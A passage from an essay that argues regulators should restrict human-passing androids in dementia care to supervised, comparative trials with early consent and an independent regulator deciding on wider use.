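Regulators should forbid the routine use of androids that pass as human in dementia care, allow plainly mechanical ones that meet the safety rules, and permit lifelike ones in supervised trials. The trials should compare the lifelike android with an identical robot that has a mechanical face, and with the same amount of time from a human visitor. To detect a modest difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need about 180 residents in each of the three groups, or 540 in all, and more if they randomised whole homes. Such a trial would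 be larger than the Paro trial but quite feasible.

Researchers should seek consent as early as possible, first recruiting people in the early stages of dementia, who can still say whether they would want such a companion later. A relative's permission is weaker, because the relative may be relieved to visit less often. Nobody should give the android the face or voice of a resident's dead husband unless she asked for that while she could still understand it. Even then, a trial should begin with less intimate fictions.

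The trial needs an end condition that outsiders can check. A health regulator, not the manufacturer, could allow wider use if the lifelike version improved residents' well-being more than the mechanical one by a margin fixed in advance, caused no more distress, and did not reduce the hours that staff and families spent with residents. If the lifelike version did no better, the restriction should stay, because there would be no reason to accept the deception. Either way, the regulator should review the rule after two years.

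This restraint would be much easier to enforce than a limit on frontier AI. Inspectors already visit care homes in many countries, and a lifelike android is hard to hide from visiting families. A country could also wait two years for trial results without giving a rival a dangerous lead. Private homes would be harder to police, because a family could buy an ordinary humanoid and add a lifelike face themselves. A government could forbid companies to sell such faces for unsupervised dementia care, but it would probably have to tolerate some families getting around the rule.
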